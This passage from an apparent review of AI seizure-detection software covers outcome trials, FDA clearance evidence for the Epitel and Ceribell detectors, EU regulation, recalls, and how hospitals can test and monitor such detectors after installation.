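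Doctors at Stanford Hospital have used Clarity's estimate of seizure burden to guide care under a protocol since July 2025. *Bedside to Bytes* describes a prospective study of the effects. The study is observational, so it will have the same difficulty separating the software's effects from those of other differences between patients.

### Epilepsy monitoring units and long-term recording

No randomised trial has tested an EEG seizure alarm in an epilepsy monitoring unit. In a study of a unit that used Persyst alarms, nurses relied more on the software than on the patient's button to notice focal seizures with impaired awareness, but the study had no comparison group without the alarm.

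A trial in a monitoring unit would be feasible. Staff in the Dutch study that CURE Epilepsy summarises responded to 67% of seizures. A trial would need about 177 independent seizures per group to have an 80% chance of showing that an alarm raises this rate to 80%. With three seizures per patient and a correlation of 0.3 between seizures from the same patient, it would need about 283 seizures from 94 patients per group. If a quarter of admissions have seizures, that means about 750 admissions across both groups, or about ten months on a ten-bed unit.

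Such a trial would work best with a fixed detector. *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* (2026) describes deep-learning detectors that can update themselves every three hours, using the patient's button presses as labels. Before any updating, they detected a median of 83% of the seizures that clinicians and technicians had marked, with 0.58 false alarms an hour, or about 14 a day. The median precision of the button presses was 50%, so the detector learns from labels that are often wrong. A trial of a detector like this would have to test the updating rule, because patients' models would soon differ.

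The deep-learning detector in *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, a protocol for a prospective trial at several centres, is probably the closest to being tested for its effect on care. The detector's developers trained the network on scalp EEG from 490 Temple patients and adjusted it on recordings from 32 people with electrodes under the skin. Technicians will screen the network's detections first, so the trial will assess the network and the technicians together.

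### Whether patients do better

No published study has shown that a deep-learning seizure detector improves patients' health. The ANSeR trial, the strongest test of any EEG detector, used an older kind of model and did not report deaths or later development. Evidence is also scarce for other medical AI. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes a study that found only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

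Detecting more seizures may not improve patients' outcomes, even when experts do the detecting. In a randomised trial of 364 adults with impaired consciousness, continuous EEG found more seizures and led to more changes in treatment than repeated short recordings, but it did not lower mortality. Another trial, in 212 newborns at high risk, compared treating every seizure on the EEG with treating only those that had outward signs, and found little evidence of a difference in death or disability at two years. Both trials were too small to rule out a benefit, but developers can't assume that finding more seizures will help patients, particularly when the available drugs don't always stop them.

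Outcome trials also have to be very large, because most monitored patients have no seizures and can't benefit from the detector. Suppose 15% of intensive-care patients on EEG have seizures, and the detector prevents a poor outcome in one in five of those patients. If half of all patients would have a poor outcome without the detector, that share would fall from 50% to 47%. A trial would need about 8,700 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than 30 times as many as the ANSeR trial analysed.

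## Regulatory clearance and the hospital's own checks

Companies can sell a seizure detector in the United States or the European Union without a trial showing that patients do better. Regulators mainly check that the software performs acceptably in the kind of patient the company says it is for. A hospital has to check whether the detector works with its own patients and amplifiers, and whether it keeps working after updates.

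### What clearance means in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) groups seizure detectors under "automatic event detection software for full-montage electroencephalograph". FDA's *TPLC* database page defines this software as an aid that marks spikes and seizures for a person reviewing a long recording. A qualified user has to verify everything it marks. The category is in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Innolitics' *OMB · Automatic Event Detection Software For Full-Montage Electroencephalograph* listed 41 cleared products in June 2026.

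A company gets clearance by showing that its software is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The two can still be quite different. In January 2024, the FDA cleared a detector from Epitel that reads four channels in patients aged six and over (FDA, 2024). Its predicate was Persyst 14, which reads a full set of scalp electrodes in adults.

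### Two clearance summaries

Epitel's public summary and the one that the FDA (2025) released for Ceribell's updated software show what kind of evidence is enough.

| | Epitel REMI-AI, January 2024 | Ceribell, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test patients | 50, of whom 31 had seizures | 1,701, of whom 842 were aged 1 to 17 |
| Reference standard | Two of three epileptologists, reading full scalp EEG recorded at the same time | Two of three neurologists, reading the recording from Ceribell's own device |
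| What counted | Seizures of at least ten seconds | Episodes in which seizures filled at least 10% of the time |
| Pass mark for sensitivity | Above 70% | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 70% |
| Pass mark for false alarms | Below 8.4 a day | Upper end of the interval at most 10.7 a day |
| Sensitivity | 86% of 87 seizures | 94% of 346 episodes |
| False alarms per day | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Epitel's reference standard is stricter, because a seizure that doesn't show on its four channels still counts as a miss. The weak point of its test is the choice of seizures. Focal seizures that spread to the whole brain made up 7% of the training seizures but 40% of the test seizures, and 27 of those 35 test seizures lasted more than 80 seconds. Long seizures are usually easier to detect, so a unit that sees mostly brief focal seizures should expect the software to detect fewer than 86% of them. The software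 is also meant for home recordings, but only four of the test patients with seizures were recorded at home.

The detector made 415 false marks and 75 correct ones, so about one mark in seven was a seizure. A doctor reviewing the recording later can tolerate that, and the FDA cleared the detector only for that use. The false-alarm rate ranged from zero in four patients to 22 a day in another.

The summary contains no results for Persyst 14 on the same recordings. Epitel's staff later ran such a comparison with a 19-channel detector that they describe only as widely used. Tosi and colleagues found that the 19-channel detector detected 65% of the seizures the experts identified, with 1.3 false alarms a day, while Epitel's detected 77% with 4.8. A finding of substantial equivalence doesn't show a buyer which balance of detection and false alarms suits a particular ward.

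Ceribell's test was much larger. The company used recordings from ordinary hospital use, excluded no patients, and did not show the readers the software's output. But the 94% sensitivity is for seizure activity that fills at least 10% of the measured time, not for single seizures. If the software measures seizure activity over five minutes, as the 2026 review of bedside EEG describes, then 10% is 30 seconds, and a lone 20-second seizure would not count in the test.

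One of the results passed only because of how Ceribell calculated the confidence interval. In patients aged 12 to 17, the software detected all ten episodes of nearly continuous seizure, and the summary gives a 95% interval of 100% to 100%. Resampling always produces that interval when the sample contains no misses. The standard exact method gives 69% to 100%, with the lower bound just short of the pass mark. Ten episodes are too few to show much about whether the software meets that mark.

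Ceribell's summary doesn't report the number of hospitals, the number of patients with seizures, how well the readers agreed, how long the recordings were, or whether hospitals in the test also supplied training data. If Ceribell treated false alarms as independent, the widths of the confidence intervals for the false-alarm rate suggest roughly 7,500 hours of recording, or four to five hours per patient. Treating false alarms as independent would make those intervals too narrow.

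Ceribell and Epitel used different limits for false alarms, so the category has no fixed pass mark. However, Epitel's second module, which notifies staff at the bedside, had the same limit as Ceribell's software and was tested on 44 patient records, according to the FDA (2024). A detector could meet that limit with ten false alarms a day per patient, which would add up to 100 a day on a ten-bed unit.

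Some products have no public summary because a company may instead file a statement promising to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) shows that Persyst did this for the October 2025 clearance of Persyst 15. 510k Database's records show that it did the same for the December 2022 and January 2025 clearances. A hospital considering Persyst 15 should write to the company for this information.

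The conditions of use are public in every case, and they are narrow. The FDA (2025) letter for Persyst 15 covers seizure detection in adults and, through a separate component, in newborns under two weeks old. Neither use includes an eight-year-old. The component for status epilepticus is not for use in epilepsy monitoring units. The letter includes the same warning about late notifications as the Encevis summary, so a ward that used Persyst's notifications as its only bedside alarm would ignore the terms of the clearance.

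### Changes after clearance

A detector can also change after the FDA has cleared it. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission, unless it fits a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorises this plan along with the device, and the plan sets out the permitted modifications and the tests each one must pass. Epitel and Ceribell have plans that let them retrain their networks on more data, but Persyst 15 has no such plan.

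The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in December 2024, adding a section on version control (RAPS, 2024). The current version dates from August 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

Ceribell has to test each update against the earlier acceptance criteria on an independent dataset. If these are the criteria in the table, an update could find 85% of the episodes instead of 94%, raise twice as many false alarms and still pass. The public summary includes no requirement that an update perform as well as the previous version. Epitel has to retest on its original validation recordings and on an updated set. Like any test set, the original recordings become less informative each time they are reused.

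Both companies have to notify customers of updates. Someone at the hospital needs to read those notices, because the study the hospital relied on when it bought the detector may have used an older network.

In January 2025, the FDA published a draft of a broader guidance on the whole life cycle of AI-enabled devices, which was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026). The final version is on the "B-list" of the FDA's guidance agenda, which holds lower-priority topics. According to RAPS, the draft covers how companies should describe their plans for monitoring a device's performance after sale. Even the final version would be a nonbinding recommendation.

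### Certification and the AI Act in the European Union

A seizure detector needs a CE mark under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls in class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer can't certify it alone. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines the technical file and the clinical evaluation. The MDR requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest risk class. European hospitals therefore usually have less public information about a detector's performance than American ones, and have to ask the manufacturer for its test data.

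The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for both manufacturers and hospitals. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, as nearly all seizure detectors do. The manufacturer will have to manage risks, document its training and test data, build in logging and human oversight, state the detector's accuracy in the instructions for use, and monitor the product after sale. Hospitals will have to, among other things, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months.

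None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act and moved their start for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, reports one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the Act, a detector on sale before the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

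The AI Act's duties for medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and the member states also have to agree. On the day of the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband, an association of German inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the exemptions would also deprive hospitals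 of some of the information they stand to gain.

### Reporting checklists for published studies

A hospital that wants more detail than a clearance summary gives has to rely on published papers. Three checklists cover what these papers should report, and each has an item worth looking for first.

Under STARD-AI, which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should report the threshold for a positive result and whether they fixed it in advance. Seizure papers often give the threshold but not when or on which patients it was chosen.

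TRIPOD+AI, the checklist for prediction models, includes an item on whether the analysis code is available. Most of the newborn studies that Song's group reviewed did not report that their code was available.

CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for randomised trials, includes an item on analysing the system's errors. For a seizure detector, this would mean listing the seizures it missed, which patients had them, and what happened next. There are too few randomised trials of seizure detectors to tell whether they usually leave this out. Retrospective papers could easily include the same list, but most report averages instead.

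A paper can satisfy every item and describe a poor detector. The checklists only make the weaknesses easier to find.

### Recalls and reported failures

Public records contain very little about detectors missing seizures. The FDA page lists 33 adverse-event reports for the category from 2022 to 2025. Most concern hardware, including nine cracks, six cases of unintended movement and five breakages. Three entries concern software. The only recall on the page, described in FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Natus NeuroworksIPELA FHD PTZ TILE KITS* (2022), was for ceiling tiles that hold a video camera and could fall on a patient.

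This is weak evidence that detectors are safe. A detector can miss one seizure in five and still meet the pass marks above, so a missed seizure is not a malfunction, and people don't report seizures they didn't notice.

Better-documented failures come from the equipment that supplies the signal:

- In 2015 the manufacturer Natus found that one version of its recording software, used with a particular amplifier, displayed the EEG with its polarity reversed. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Neuro Works* (2016) gives the number of units as 56.
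- In June 2025 Natus recalled a unit for monitoring newborns because the electrode labels were on backwards. The California Department of Public Health's *California Device Recall Information Sheet* warns that doctors could misjudge where a seizure was.
- In May 2026 a recall began for an amplifier that, when hospitals linked two or four together, could show the traces from different units one second apart. Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA Recall* (2026) mentions two complaints.

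A seizure detector that reads the same faulty signal would analyze the wrong waveform, although these notices don't cover detectors. The one-second shift would be the most damaging, since subtracting one electrode's signal from another's recorded a second earlier produces a channel that doesn't correspond to any activity in the brain. The shift affected only recordings with 128 or more channels, which few hospitals use on the scalp.

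The detection software can also stop during live recording. Persyst's release notes for version 15 Rev.C, in a section on intracranial recordings, describe a file-size limit that had caused this. The same release removed an email notification option that Persyst considered outdated, so a ward still using it would have lost those alerts by installing the update.

### The hospital's acceptance test

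An acceptance test runs the exact version and settings that the hospital will use on the hospital's own recordings and compares the results with a written target. The target could be the example claim for a monitoring unit, that the detector finds at least 85% of seizures with no more than three false alarms per patient per day. The test has five steps.

1. Compare the cleared or certified use with the planned one, including the patients' ages, the electrodes and whether anyone will rely on live alarms. Record the software version and every setting.
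2. Check the signal. A technician taps each electrode in turn and confirms that the artefact appears in the right channels, then sends in a calibration signal of known size and polarity. This would catch reversed polarity and swapped labels.
3. Run the detector silently on consecutive patients, including those who turn out to have no seizures.
4. Have at least two readers, and preferably three, mark the seizures without seeing the detector's marks.
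5. Score the output with rules chosen beforehand, and compare the result with the target.

The fourth step takes the most time. Forty patient-days are 960 hours of EEG, which would take each reader 192 hours at the Temple annotators' pace. Scheuer's experts read about eight times as fast, which would bring it down to 23 hours. A hospital can save time by having one person read everything and the others check only the marked events and a sample of the rest, but the readers would then no longer be independent.

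#### Working out the false alarm rate

Suppose the detector raises 100 false alarms in the 40 patient-days, or 2.5 a day. If false alarms were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 2.0 to 3.0, and the detector would just meet the limit of three.

False alarms are rarely independent. Suppose the 40 days come from ten patients recorded for four days each, and one patient had 60 of the 100 alarms because of a loose electrode. That patient averaged 15 alarms a day, and the other nine averaged about 1.1. Resampling the ten patients gives an interval of 1.1 to 5.3 alarms a day, so the hospital can't tell from this test whether the detector meets the limit. Another week of recording would help more than any further analysis. The hospital should also find out why the electrode came loose, since the same thing will happen after installation.

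#### Working out the sensitivity

Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1², or about 62, independent seizures. Seizures cluster in patients, so the required number is larger by a factor of the design effect. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 between seizures from the same patient and a full ten-bed unit with four-day stays, where a quarter of patients have seizures.

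| Seizures per patient who has any | Seizures needed | Patients with seizures | Admissions | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 248 | 14 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 9 |
| 6 | 154 | 26 | 104 | 6 |

The same unit collects 40 patient-days in four days, so a hospital can learn within a couple of weeks whether the false alarms are tolerable, but it needs two or three months to measure sensitivity. Stored recordings of past patients can shorten that time. If the archive keeps only clips around known seizures, it includes only the seizures that somebody noticed, and the hospital can't use it to measure the false alarm rate.

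A small hospital may never collect 62 seizures in a reasonable time. If its detector finds 17 of 20, the interval for sensitivity runs from about 62% to 97%, which is enough to rule out a broken installation but little more. Such a hospital can pool its results with those of others that use the same version and similar equipment.

If the detector fails the hospital's checks, the hospital can reject it, limit it to offline review, or change the threshold. If it changes the threshold, it needs to test the detector again on a new set of patients.

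### Monitoring after installation

The alarm log is the easiest thing to monitor. Each entry should contain the time, the bed, the software version, whether the alarm was real and when somebody reached the patient. From these entries the hospital can calculate false alarms per patient per day and response times, and compare them with the acceptance test and with its records from before installation.

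A fall in the number of alarms deserves as much attention as a rise. At 2.5 false alarms per patient per day, ten beds produce about 12 in a 12-hour shift. Unless nearly all of these come from one or two patients, a shift with none probably means that the software has stopped, has lost its connection or is receiving a bad signal. Replaying a stored seizure through the system every week and checking that the alarm sounds at the nursing station takes a few minutes and tests most of the chain from EEG signal to alarm.

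The log doesn't include seizures the detector missed. The easiest way to find them is to check whether the detector marked each seizure that patients, nurses or doctors reported. Suppose the unit reports 40 seizures a month and the detector should find 80% of them, or 32. If seizures were independent, it would find 26 or fewer in about one month in 50 by chance. Clustering makes such months more common, so one is a reason to investigate but not proof that the detector has got worse.

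Finding seizures that nobody reported requires reviewing a sample of recordings, and a purely random sample is inefficient. A ten-bed unit with forty seizures a month has about 0.125 seizures per patient-day. If the detector misses a fifth of them, a reader would have to review 40 patient-days on average to find one miss. Patients with known seizures have about 0.5 a day in this example, so the reader would find one miss per ten patient-days of their recordings. Most of the sample should come from these patients, but a smaller part should come from patients with no reported seizures, because a miss there may change the diagnosis.

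#### Retesting after changes

The hospital has reason to retest the detector after any change to the software, its settings, the amplifiers, their firmware, the filters or the electrodes, and when it will be used on a new group of patients, such as children. For software updates, the hospital can keep its labelled recordings from the acceptance test, run the old and new versions on them, and review every event on which they differ. This takes hours instead of months. The hospital should not give these recordings to the supplier, which may end up training on them.

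Stored recordings can't test a new amplifier or electrode cap, because they were made with the old one. After a hardware change, the hospital has to repeat the signal check and run the detector silently on new patients for long enough to compare the false alarm rate with the rate before the change. Forty patient-days are a reasonable minimum.

#### Criteria for switching off

Staff are more likely to switch off a failing detector promptly if the hospital has written down beforehand when to do so and named a person who can make the decision. The numbers below are examples for a unit whose limit is three false alarms a day.

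| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The software stops, shows the wrong patient, or its alarms don't reach the nursing station | Switch it off as an alarm at once |
| The weekly replay of a stored seizure raises no alarm | Switch it off until somebody finds the cause |
| The unit averages more than six false alarms per patient per day for three days | Check electrodes, filters and recent updates, and switch off if the rate hasn't fallen a day later |
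| One patient has more than 20 false alarms a day | Fix the electrodes; if that fails, silence the alarm for that bed and tell the staff |
| The detector finds 26 or fewer of the month's 40 reported seizures | Stop relying on it as an alarm while readers examine the misses |
| Nurses reach patients later than they did before installation | Review whether staff have come to depend on the alarm or to ignore it |

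Switching off the detector is also risky, because nurses may have stopped watching the screens as closely as they did before it was in use. The plan should state who will take over watching them and when.

In the United States, a hospital must also report to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death, and must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. This rule could apply when a patient dies after a seizure that the detector missed, even if the software was performing within its published sensitivity.
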